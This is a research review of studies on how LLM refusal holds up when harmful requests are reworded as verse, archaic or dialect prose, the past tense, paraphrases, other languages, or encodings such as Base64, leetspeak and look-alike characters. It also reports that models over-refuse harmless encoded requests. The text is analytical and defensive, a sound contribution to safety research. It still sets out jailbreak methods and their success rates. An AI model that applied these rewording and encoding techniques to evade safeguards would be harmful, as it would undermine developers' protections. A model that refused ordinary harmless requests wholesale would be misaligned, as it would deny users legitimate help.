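If an unfamiliar style were enough to defeat refusal, other unusual styles should work as well as verse. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on five other styles, including archaic theological language, bureaucratic jargon and stream of consciousness, but each also gave the model an interpretive task, such as settling a debate. By contrast, in one condition of *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026), a model simply translated 50 harmful requests into classical Chinese, a literary language that few people now write.

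| Change to the request | Models | Direct request in English | Changed request | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse, converted by a model | 25 | 8.1% | 43.1% | Explicit terms, length |
| Archaic theological wording | 31 | 3.8% | 64.7% | Added task, hidden aim |
| Stream of consciousness | 31 | 3.8% | 36.8% | Added task, hidden aim |
| Classical Chinese | GPT-4o | 2% | 2% | The language |
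| Classical Chinese | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 2% | 8% | The language |

The archaic styles at the top and bottom of the range differ by more than 50 points. Classical Chinese is an unusual form for a request, yet models still refused almost every request that was translated into it without other changes. Xu found the same for Shanghainese and Cantonese, where plain translations succeeded 0 to 4% of the time. These figures are rough because each test used 50 requests, but they indicate that archaic or regional wording has little or no effect by itself. The added tasks and hidden aims in Galisai and colleagues' benchmark probably account for much of its high success rates.

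Ordinary differences in formality can affect refusal more than a change of language does. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on harmful requests in Bengali. Answers were at least partly harmful 63.3% of the time when the request resembled a newspaper investigation, and 45.8% when it resembled a casual message. This 17-point gap is larger than the 13-point gap between direct English requests and formal Bengali ones, and the researchers conclude that register has a stronger effect than language.

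The comparison mixes style with framing. The formal requests were framed as a news report and the casual ones as a friend asking for help, so the models may have responded to who seemed to be asking, and why. The step from English to formal Bengali also added the journalistic framing, so it does not isolate the effect of language. The casual requests, which mixed Bengali with English, are probably at least as far from the usual safety data as newspaper prose is. If distance from that data were what mattered, they should have bypassed refusal more often than they did.

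Evidence on colloquial English is thinner. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found almost no refusals when users wrote their instructions in African American English or Singlish. But it compared these prompts with ones in which users stated their identity, which itself made refusal much more likely.

Models seem to recognise research misconduct whether or not they refuse to help with it. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026), eight models refused 52% of requests for help with research misconduct. When the researchers turned the requests into questions about whether the conduct was acceptable, refusal rose to 88%. The models recognised more than 94% of the rewritten prompts as misconduct. However, asking whether something is acceptable is different from asking for help with it, so the rewriting changes what the user wants as much as how the request is worded.

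Training explains some effects of style more directly. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on examples in a particular style made models more vulnerable to harmful requests in that same style. Under the fourth premise, refusal fails on inputs that refusal training did not cover. This result suggests an additional cause, which is that ordinary training may have taught the model to fulfil requests in a certain style. Verse could be one such style, since most poems and requests for poems in training data are harmless.

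### Verse in translation

If verse defeats refusal through something that languages share, a translated poem should keep most of its effect. Existing studies do not show whether it does. Bisconti and colleagues wrote their 20 poems in English and Italian but report a single rate for both, and they converted the 1,200 prompts on their longer list to verse only in English. They list other languages as untested. Queiroz argues that verse might have a different effect in Portuguese, which has freer word order and traditions of improvised and sung verse, but he did no experiments. He also objects that the original study cannot separate the effect of verse from the effects of novelty or complexity, because it did not vary metre, rhyme or any other formal property.

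The nearest evidence concerns other attacks. *IndicJR* (2026) found that adversarial prompts from English often still worked in South Asian languages, with average transfer rates from about 59% in Nepali and Odia to 70% in Urdu and Hindi. Models often already refuse less reliably in those languages, so these rates don't isolate the effect of the adversarial prompts.

Translation could help explain how verse gets past refusal, because a literal translation keeps a poem's metaphors but usually loses its rhyme and metre. Researchers could translate the same poems into French twice, once literally and once as rhyming verse, and compare both with plain French versions of the requests. If verse works mainly by replacing the request's usual words, the literal translation should succeed about as often as the English poem. If sound and form matter, only the rhyming translation should. French suits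 the test because models refuse most plain requests in French, whereas they answer so many in Yoruba that verse could raise the number only slightly.

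## What encodings do to refusal

An encoding keeps all of a request's words, unlike a poem, which usually replaces many of them. But a model has to recover the encoded words before it can recognise any harm in them. In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used Base64 to get past refusal training, and another team used ciphers to get past GPT-4's.

The third premise can explain a failure to refuse an encoded request only if the model decodes the request, because otherwise the model has no representation of its content.

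### From characters to words

A model can read French, despite its differences from English, because it has seen a lot of French in training. Its tokeniser splits French text into mostly familiar pieces, and its early layers have learned what those pieces mean. Encoded text breaks into fragments that rarely occur in that order elsewhere. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports that replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes roughly quadruples the number of tokens, even though the sentence looks almost the same.

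The model can recover the meaning inside its layers. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, split multiple-choice questions into single letters and looked for the original words in the activations of three models. For each layer they computed

R = |T ∩ P| / |T|

where T is the set of tokens in the normally written question, and P is the set of tokens that rank among the five best matches for the vector at any letter. If four of a question's six tokens turn up in a layer, R is 0.67. The highest scores ranged from about 51% to 97%, depending on the model and the test.

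The models also used the words they had rebuilt. Accuracy dropped sharply when Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction from its letters starting in the early layers, but changed little when they started in the late layers. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in the early layers reduced both R and accuracy. Gemma 2 9B lost 4 to 8 points of accuracy on split text, while Llama 3.2 3B lost 31 to 36. However, the letters were unchanged and in their usual order, so the models did not have to undo any substitution.

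A cipher adds a rule that the model has to know or work out. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) tested whether models can work out such a rule by swapping many of the words in its examples, either by a fixed rule or at random. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified product reviews correctly 72.3% of the time under the fixed rule and 64.7% under random swaps. The logit lens showed the deeper layers favouring the substitute words more as the number of examples grew, so the model had picked up part of the rule. The gain is small, and swapped words are easier to undo than swapped letters.

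A model can also decode a request by writing it out in plain text in its output. It then processes that text like any other, but by then it has already begun to reply.

### How much decoding each encoding needs

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests in several forms, and counted misreadings separately from refusals.

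| Encoding | What the model has to do | Replies that misread the request | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.3% | 22.9% |
| Look-alike characters | Match each strange letter to a familiar one | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Leetspeak | Tell which digits stand for letters | 36.5% | 2.4% |
| Base64 | Convert every group of four characters into three bytes | 65.6% | 0.1% |

Base64 is the hardest of these partly because it hides the boundaries between letters. It encodes text three bytes at a time, so the same word can come out in three different ways depending on where it starts within a group. Letter ciphers keep one character per letter but can be just as hard for small models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of its models could decode ROT13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet.

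Base64 looks like an excellent safety measure in the last column mainly because the models misread the encoded prompts. In plain text, the five models gave 343 harmful answers, most of them from Mistral 7B. In Base64, 299 of those became misreadings and only 34 became safe responses. Mistral sometimes wrote that it had decoded the text and then did a harmless task it had made up, such as giving a recipe for tomato sauce. The misreading rates may be somewhat too high, because a human annotator used that label less often than the model judge did.

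Refusal can carry over to an encoded request only if the model can decode the request, so results from a model that can't are not evidence for or against transfer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* therefore excludes Llama 3.1 8B, which could not read Base64, from its Base64 test. It keeps Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, and about a fifth of their replies to harmful Base64 prompts scored above a low threshold for harmfulness.

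When a model refuses a harmful request in an encoding it can read, the refusal may come from safety training on that encoding rather than from transfer. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers have probably added common ciphers such as Base64 to the safety training of newer models. They also found that better reasoning helps models decode unfamiliar ciphers, which makes the models more vulnerable to harmful requests written in them.

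Some models can read an encoding but don't use that ability when they answer. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) tested ten open models on Arabic in Latin letters and digits (Arabizi), Hindi in a fixed Latin transcription (ITRANS) and English in leetspeak. On average, the models refused 93 to 98% of harmful requests in the normal script and 25 to 48% of the rewritten ones. Between 52 and 64% of the replies to rewritten requests were about something else, and only 1% of all replies contained specific harmful content, so most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers.

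Bin Safi then showed models a rewritten request with four similar candidate meanings and read their choice from the next-token probabilities, so the models could not refuse. Qwen3 4B chose correctly for 78.5% of the Arabizi requests, compared with 25% by chance. In ordinary use, it refused 5% of harmful requests in Arabizi and 94% in Arabic script. Choosing between four meanings is easier than reading unaided because the options supply most of the content, but the model could still recover much more of the meaning than it used.

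### The harm gap

Most tests of encodings use only harmful requests. A high refusal rate on these could mean that the model still recognises harm, or that it refuses anything in that form. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* separates the two by also encoding harmless requests. It uses the harm gap:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

The gap is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing.

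The researchers gave four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They tested each request in plain text and with look-alike characters. In the look-alike version, they also added a template sentence to indicate that the request was encoded.

In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, so its harm gap was 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82. With look-alike characters, it refused 99 of each, so the gap was 0.

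| Model | Harmful: plain text | Harmful: look-alikes | Harmless: plain text | Harmless: look-alikes | Gap: plain text | Gap: look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | +0.81 | +0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | +0.79 | +0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | +0.37 | +0.28 |

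A test with only harmful requests would rank Llama as the safest of the four on encoded text. It would also show a large improvement in Mistral, which refused 38 harmful requests in plain text and 91 in look-alike characters. But Mistral's refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1 to 63. With look-alikes, the four models' refusal rates differ by only 0.08 on harmful requests, barely more than chance would produce in four identical models, but by 0.69 on harmless ones. The gap between Mistral's refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests shrank by 0.09, the only loss among the four models that could be due to chance.

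Poor reading does not explain the result. When asked to restate the request, the models could do so for 88 to 98% of the harmful look-alike prompts. Three of them had rates on the harmless prompts within 2 points of their rates on the harmful ones. Tülu 3's rate was 10 points lower on the harmless prompts, too small a gap to account for its refusals of them.

"Refused" here includes replies that only repeated the encoded text or had nothing to do with the request, because the judge model was instructed to count both as refusals. Two other models labelled a sample of the replies, and by their labels an estimated 49% and 63% of the judge's refusals were of these kinds. Leaving out the replies that repeated the encoded text changes Llama's gap by only 0.002. But the count still includes irrelevant replies, which Maddula counts as misreadings and Bin Safi found so often. It is therefore safer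 to say that Llama stopped answering both harmful and harmless requests than that it declined them all.

With that reservation, look-alike characters have nearly the opposite effect to the past tense, which gets harmful answers because models fail to refuse. With look-alikes, the models refuse often, but Llama doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones at all, and the other three do so only partly.

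*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes a test in which Handa and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful requests to make them harmless, then encoded them in five ciphers. In one cipher, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrongly treated 40% of the requests as unsafe. The rewritten requests kept their alarming vocabulary, though, so some of these errors may be ordinary over-refusal.

### The template or the characters

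The look-alike requests also came with a template, so either the characters or the template could have caused the loss. To tell which, the researchers put the template around plain text. They also tried a second encoding, the bold mathematical letters that Unicode provides as separate characters. The table shows the harm gap in each case. The gap varied by up to 0.06 between repeated runs, so some figures differ slightly from those above.

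| Model | Plain text | Template, plain text | Template, look-alikes | Template, bold letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | +0.77 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | +0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | Cannot read it |

In Llama, the template alone accounts for 0.67 of the total loss of 0.84. When the template was used with every letter in plain text, the model refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests. The template also causes most of the loss in Tülu 3. In Qwen it has almost no effect, and the characters account for nearly all of the loss. In Mistral the template raises the gap, but the characters lower it.

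The template in this control wrongly describes plain text as encoded. A model might try to decode the text anyway, or reply only that it isn't encoded, and the judge could count either reply as a refusal. The result still matters for the third premise, because most of Llama's loss comes from an English sentence about encodings and so cannot be due to how the model represents the encoded characters.

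Bold letters affect refusal differently from look-alikes. Llama refused 59 of the harmful requests in bold and 41 of the harmless ones, so it made both kinds of mistake about equally often. Tülu 3 refused only 44 of the harmful requests, down from 95 in plain text, and 6 of the harmless ones. It mostly errs by failing to refuse, much as it does with past-tense requests. Yet its harm gap in bold, +0.38, is close to the +0.43 it has with look-alikes, where it refuses far too much. The gap measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, but not which way it errs, so readers also need the two refusal rates.

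Mistral could not read the bold letters at all and refused all 200 requests. All four models also refused nearly everything in two encodings that none of them could read. Judged on harmful requests alone, these results would rank as the safest in the study.

### Training that improves both conditions

Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint from the end of each post-training stage, so the researchers could follow the harm gap through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and finally reinforcement learning.

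| After | Plain text: harmful | Harmless | Gap | Look-alikes: harmful | Harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.45 | +0.55 | 0.99 | 0.79 | +0.20 |
| Preference training | 0.96 | 0.17 | +0.79 | 0.90 | 0.61 | +0.29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.16 | +0.80 | 0.94 | 0.48 | +0.46 |

The gap rose by 0.25 in plain text and by 0.26 with look-alikes, almost entirely because the model refused fewer harmless requests. The two gaps differed by 0.35 at the start, 0.50 in the middle and 0.34 at the end. Refusal of harmful look-alike requests fell slightly over the same stages, from 0.99 to 0.94, so testing only harmful requests would not have shown the improvement.

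Whether the training repairs the damage depends on the measure. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* concludes that it never does, but the look-alike gap grew from 36% to 58% of the plain-text gap.

Either way, the result counts against a strict version of the fourth premise, that refusal training affects only the representations to which developers apply it. The training data presumably contained little or no text in look-alike characters, but the model still became better at telling harmful from harmless requests written in them. Some of what it learned from plain text evidently carried over.

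### Looking for the harm signal

The researchers also tried to measure whether the models still represented harm in the encoded requests. They fitted a probe to activations from plain text and applied it to look-alike versions of new requests, where it separated harmful from harmless ones with an AUC between 0.62 and 0.81, below what probes achieved in plain text. They withdrew an earlier, almost perfect result because they had fitted that probe to plain versions of the same requests they tested it on, so it could have succeeded by matching individual requests. The lower scores may mean that the harm signal is weaker under the encoding, but the researchers make no claim about that.

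*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, examines the question with better controls in two guard models, which classify prompts as safe or unsafe instead of answering them. The team fitted a probe for harm to plain-text versions of half the requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half. In Llama Guard 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's AUC was 0.845 for requests written in look-alike characters, compared with 0.935 for new requests in plain text. The probe can still detect harm after the characters change, though less reliably. Because Llama Guard has had its own training, this does not show that the chat version of Llama also keeps the signal.

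When invisible zero-width characters were inserted between the letters of harmful requests, each guard passed 7 or 8 of every 100 requests as safe even though the probe detected the harm. This resembles the last of the three points of failure, where a model represents harm but does not act on it. However, the probe does not show that the guard could have used that information in its verdict.

The team could not get reliable measurements for real ciphers. In Llama Guard, the probe's readings for 17 of the 19 encodings would have passed an ordinary significance test, but only three passed all the controls. In the most striking early result, the guard seemed to represent text in a letter-shift cipher as harmful 77% of the time but blocked none of it. That reading had passed a control for text length, but Llama 3.1 8B cannot decode the cipher at all, so the team concluded that the probe was picking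 up other surface features.

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, followed the signal that precedes refusal through the layers of three chat models. In plain text, an attention head partway through each network helped start a push towards refusal, which later heads strengthened. Frank then taught the models a letter cipher by example and encoded the requests with it. The signal fell by 88% in Phi-4-mini and 70% in Gemma 2 2B. It also fell by 66% in Qwen3 8B, where the prompts were about censored political topics instead of harm. The models mostly decoded the text or treated it as a puzzle.

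At the layer of that early head, encoded requests scored about the same as harmless ones. In Phi-4-mini's later layers, their score rose above the harmless level. The model may have decoded the request too late for the head to respond, but the rise could also come from handling a cipher. Frank leaves the question open.

Copying the head's plain-text activation into the encoded runs made Phi-4-mini refuse 58 of 120 requests, up from none, by an automatic count that no person checked. The later part of the mechanism evidently still worked once it received the signal. The same test restored no refusals in Qwen, but there were few to restore, since Qwen refused in only 9 of its 120 plain-text replies by the same count.

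### Decoding before answering

If the request reaches the harm signal too late, having the model write it out in normal script first should increase refusals. Bin Safi asked five models to convert each rewritten request back into its normal script, then sent each model its own conversion as a new request. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. Gemma 3 4B refused 34% of harmful ITRANS requests before conversion and 86% after. It refused 100% of the same requests in ordinary Hindi script. Refusals tended to rise more where the model decoded more accurately. When a model mistook a harmful word for a harmless one, it answered the harmless request.

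Some models seem to recognise harm while they are still decoding. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) reports that when Claude was asked to decrypt simple ciphers, it exactly reproduced 71% of harmless texts but only 46% of harmful instructions. For GPT-4o the difference was 6 points. Claude's difference was probably larger because it sometimes refused once it had read enough of the text to recognise the harm.

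Models that reason before answering can decode a request while they reason. OpenAI trains its o-series models to reason about its safety rules, so they can check the decoded request against those rules. This does not always work. Base64-style prompts were among the few that got past o3 in OpenAI's 2025 tests. Models that start answering immediately may recognize a harmful request too late. This happened with code-based attacks, where the signals for harm and refusal rose only during the answer.

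### Refusal by another route

If refusal works the same way in an encoding as in plain text, removing the English refusal direction should also stop refusals in the encoding. Bin Safi tested this with leetspeak, in which Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.2 3B refuse 88 to 89% of harmful requests. Removing the direction turned only 12 of 41 refusals into compliance in Gemma, and at most 2% in Llama.

The refusal direction carries over better between scripts and languages. Removing Gemma's Arabic direction made it comply with all 17 Arabizi requests it had refused, and removing Llama's Arabic direction affected 51% of its English refusals. The Llama result on leetspeak is the weaker of the two, because removing the model's English direction undid only 22 to 30% of its refusals even in English.

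A model can therefore refuse encoded requests without depending much on the direction that English and Arabic share. The models may have learned a separate way to refuse harmful leetspeak. They may also be reacting to leetspeak itself, whatever the request, because people often use it to get past filters. In that case they would refuse harmless leetspeak nearly as often as harmful leetspeak, and the harm gap would be close to zero.

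## Competing explanations of the difference

A shared representation is one possible reason why refusal transfers to French but not to the past tense. At least four other factors could produce the same difference, and more than one may contribute.

### Five explanations and their predictions

The 2024 explanation assumes that translations of a request share a representation, that changes in tense, style or encoding move the request away from it, and that refusal training affects only the representations developers apply it to.

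A second explanation is that models refuse only requests in forms their safety data covers, and that this data includes refusals of requests in several languages but few of requests in the past tense or in verse. The apparent transfer to German would then result from direct training on German examples.

The difference may also depend on whether a change preserves the meaning of a request. If models respond to meaning, they should treat a translation like the original, but a question about the past may deserve a different answer.

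Alternatively, models may refuse based on words that often appeared in harmful training requests. A translated request contains equivalents of these words, which a model may also recognise, whereas a request rewritten as a poem can leave them out.

The last explanation is that the difference depends on whether the model can read the form at all. It assumes that a model refuses every harmful request it understands, so refusal fails only when the model doesn't understand the request.

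The table shows what each explanation predicts for a harmful request. "As in plain text" means the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

| Explanation | German | Yoruba | Past tense | Future tense | Verse | Look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | Refuses | Answers, if the model maps Yoruba poorly | Answers | Answers | Answers | As in plain text, if the model rebuilds the words |
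| Coverage | Refuses | Answers | Answers | Answers, unless the data covers it | Answers | Answers |
| Preserved meaning | Refuses | Refuses | Often answers | Answers less often than in the past tense | Refuses | As in plain text |
| Telltale words | Refuses | Answers, if the model does not know the words | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | As in plain text, if the model rebuilds the words |
| Ability to read | Refuses | Misreads the request | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | As in plain text |
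| What models do | Mostly refuse | Three open models mostly answer | Often answer | Answer less often than in the past tense | Depends on the developer | Refuse harmful requests and many harmless ones |

All five explanations predict refusal in German, so this result, the most common evidence for a shared representation, does not favour that explanation over the other four. Only the preserved-meaning explanation predicts the gap between past and future tense without a further assumption, but its predictions are wrong for Yoruba and for the many models that answer requests in verse. None of the five predicts that models refuse harmless requests written in look-alike characters. Explaining this requires the further assumption that an unusual form can itself trigger refusal.

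### What mismatched generalisation leaves open

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, introduced the term *mismatched generalisation* for cases where a request lies within what a model learned in pretraining but outside what its safety training covered. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later applied the term to the past tense. Pretraining uses much more varied text than safety training, so models learn abilities, such as reading Base64, that safety training may never cover. Wei and colleagues distinguish this from competing objectives, where a prompt creates a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse.

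The term describes the pattern without explaining it. Wei and colleagues list translation among their examples, along with Base64, leetspeak and synonyms. Whether a model refuses in French or answers in Yoruba, the result can be described afterwards as safety training that did or did not generalise far enough. Predicting either result would require measuring how far each form lies from the safety data before testing the model. Measuring the distance between activations would not be enough, because refusal depends on the direction of a shift.

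Researchers can test this idea. If it is correct, a model cannot fail in this way on text it cannot read, and adding examples of a form to the safety data should reduce failures on that form. Wei and colleagues also expect that larger models could become more vulnerable, because they gain abilities that safety training does not cover unless developers extend it.

### How training in one form affects another

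Miao and colleagues analyse transfer between languages in a way that also applies to tense and style. Let g(en) be the gradient of the loss for refusing a request in English, which lists how quickly that loss rises as each of the model's weights increases. A small training step changes the weights by −η g(en), where η is the step size. The loss for refusing the same request in another form, f, then changes by approximately

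ΔL(f) ≈ −η [ g(f) · g(en) ]

If the dot product is positive, training in English also makes refusal more likely in the other form. In its strictest version, the fourth premise implies that the product is zero for every form with a distinct representation. If the training also includes examples in form f, with weight α, the change becomes

ΔL(f) ≈ −η [ g(f) · g(en) + α ‖g(f)‖² ]

As an invented example, suppose g(en) is (3, 1), the French gradient is (2, 1), and the past-tense gradient is (0, 1). With η = 0.1, a step on the English example lowers the French loss by 0.7 and the past-tense loss by 0.1. Adding a past-tense example with α = 1 doubles the past-tense reduction to 0.2.

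The added term is never negative, so direct training helps whatever the reason for the original failure. Fine-tuning on past-tense refusals works under most of the explanations, so its success is weak evidence for any of them.

Miao and colleagues applied the formula to the weights in safety pathways that two languages share. They compared how neurons in those pathways responded to harmful and harmless text, rather than measuring the gradients themselves. They found that the responses in English and in each of the other languages pointed in broadly similar directions, and that the responses were generally more similar for languages with more pretraining text.

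### Which languages the safety data covers

Meta trained its Llama 3 models to refuse in several languages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages, partly because safety policies are subtle and context differs between languages. Meta therefore considered safety data for each language essential. Some languages benefited from transfer, while others needed more data of their own. The report gives no figures for these experiments, but its conclusion conflicts with the first premise as Andriushchenko and Flammarion state it.

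Llama 3.1 may refuse harmful requests in German because Meta trained it to refuse in German, but direct training in each language does not explain all of its behaviour. Meta officially supports eight languages in Llama 3.1, including German and Thai but not Dutch, Russian or Korean. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the 8B model complied with at most 3.8% of harmful requests in Dutch and Russian, and with 10.0% in Thai. If only direct training mattered, the model should have complied less often in Thai than in Dutch or Russian. Unless Meta's safety data also covered unsupported languages, some refusal must have transferred to Dutch and Russian. Compliance was much higher in Korean, which fits the direct training explanation better.

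Meta's testers list a lack of safety data, weak generalisation and less testing as possible reasons for harmful answers in low-resource languages. They add that these answers are often poor, which suggests that weak comprehension also plays a part.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. To tell whether a finished model's refusals in a given language come from transfer or direct training, outsiders would need to know how many of its safety examples were in each language. Otherwise, they would need to run an experiment that controls the training languages.

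### Training in one language and testing in others

Krasnodębska and colleagues did this with 12 European languages. They took Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which others had removed the refusal direction, and taught them to refuse again using direct preference optimisation with 2,889 pairs of answers per language. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer. The first group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The second is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which have fewer resources.

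| Training data | 8B: first group | 8B: second group | 70B: first group | 70B: second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusal removed | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training in English alone restored most refusals in every language. Training in the other eleven languages also restored most refusals in English, where the 8B model's rate fell from 74.7% to 2.5%. A strict coverage explanation predicts neither result.

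Krasnodębska and colleagues nevertheless conclude that training on English alone is not enough. Their 70B results support this, especially in Slovenian, where English-only training left the rate at 19.8%. But their 8B model did better on average with English-only training than with training on all twelve languages. The twelve-language set also contained twelve times as many examples, so the 70B model's improvement may come from the amount of data as well as the range of languages.

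Some of the transfer in the 8B model may depend on the model answering in a different language from the request. After English-only training, it replied in the language of the request much less often, and the rate fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If it switched to English, it may have reached a refusal through English words. The 70B model almost always replied in the language of the request, and transfer to the second group was weaker.

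The effect also depended on which language the 8B model was trained in. English training cut harmful answers in Latvian from 53.9% to 6.2%, a reduction of 89%. Latvian training cut harmful answers in English from 74.7% to 35.0%, a reduction of only 53%. The dot product in the formula is the same in both directions, so overlap between the two languages cannot by itself explain the difference. The Latvian examples, which models generated, may have been worse, or the 8B model may have learned less from them.

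Miao and colleagues also trained models on English safety data alone, updating only the weights in English safety pathways. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average rate of harmful answers across five languages from 12.3% to 3.9% on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. Adding translated examples lowered it to 2.3%, so English data alone achieved 84% of the total reduction. In Qwen3 8B, English-only training did not lower the MultiJail rate, which was 23.4% afterward, compared with 8.3% after multilingual training. Qwen's original rate was either 15.2% or 22.8%. The paper lists 15.2% for MultiJail and 22.8% for AdvBench, but may have swapped them, since MultiJail is the harder set elsewhere in the paper.

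Leaving one language out of training gave a similar result in Gemma. On MultiJail, the share of harmful answers in the language left out fell from 10.2% to 1.9% in Korean and from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali.

All of these models had already been through safety training. Removing a refusal direction does not erase everything a model has learned about refusing. Even without it, the 8B model gave harmful answers to only 26% of German requests. English training may therefore have reactivated refusals that developers had taught in other languages. The results favour shared components over entirely separate training for each language, but they do not show that English training created those components.

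The extent of sharing across languages also varies between models. According to *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), refusal is less universal in models whose internal features for harmless requests depend strongly on language. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports that strengthening a safety direction computed from either English or Arabic also improved refusal in the other language, though the size of the improvement varied between models.

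### Rewording within English

Bianchi and colleagues found early on that refusal trained on questions transferred poorly to instructions. Training on an even mixture of questions and instructions worked about as well as training on instructions alone. A question and an instruction can ask for the same content in the same language, so neither a change of meaning nor poor comprehension easily explains the poor transfer. If refusal depended only on a shared representation of meaning, it should survive most rewordings in English, including this one.

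This failure runs in the opposite direction from the past-tense attack, which often turns instructions into questions.

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested ordinary rewording on a larger scale. For each of the same 100 harmful requests used in the past-tense study, they generated about 1,000 paraphrases and about 1,000 related questions that included more specific details. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers.

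| Model | Original request | Average paraphrase | At least one paraphrase | Average related question | At least one related question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.2% | 67% | 3.6% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 1.5% | 53% | 1.9% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 26.4% | 92% | 12.3% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 35.7% | 91% | 9.5% | 97% |

Addepalli and colleagues conclude that safety training generalises poorly to natural prompts. The rates of at least one success in 1,000 tries support this, but on average GPT-4o refused or otherwise gave a safe answer to about 98% of paraphrases, so rewording usually does not prevent refusal.

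If every request had the same 2.2% chance of success per paraphrase, 20 tries would succeed on about 37% of requests, or fewer if the chance varied between requests. Past-tense versions succeeded on 65% of the same requests within 20 tries, as judged by Llama-3 70B. That judge had the same instructions as Addepalli and colleagues' judge but a different underlying model. Unfamiliar wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of the past tense.

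Addepalli and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models on the original requests. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to only 3 of the 100 requests, even with 100 samples of each, while Mistral did so for 70. If they are right, the newer models' refusals of the originals show little about generalisation, but their refusals of most paraphrases show that the training spread to nearby wordings.

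Addepalli and colleagues also report that the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell as they required questions to be more similar to the original. This is consistent with the fourth premise, that refusal weakens further from the training examples, but the scoring method may also explain it. They counted an attack as successful if any question that met the similarity threshold worked. If they used the same 100 requests at every threshold, raising it could only remove questions, so the rate could never rise. The average success rate at each level of similarity would be a better test.

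Adversarial training provides more direct evidence that a defence can fail to extend beyond the form of attack it was trained on. The past-tense study included R2D2, a model trained against optimised strings of gibberish. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that putting requests to R2D2 in the past tense succeeded for 98% of them, or 56% under the stricter Llama-3 judge. Direct requests already succeeded 23% of the time, and R2D2 is a single model, so this evidence is limited. GPT-4o shows a similar contrast. Under the Llama-3 judge, gibberish strings made for another model succeeded on only 1% of requests, compared with 65% for the past tense.

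### Refusal attached to wording

Refusal training can also extend to harmless requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harm from requests used to train a model to refuse, keeping as much of the other wording as possible. For example, a request for help making a deceptive video might become a request for help making a video.

They tested these harmless versions on a Llama 3 model that others had modified to refuse less. It refused 3.6% of them before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, in a run that gave refusals a fifth of the weight. Three increasingly loose paraphrases reduced the rate to 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4%. The training therefore made the model refuse requests it had not been trained to refuse, which contradicts a strict version of the fourth premise. The effect weakened as the wording changed, which supports a milder version.

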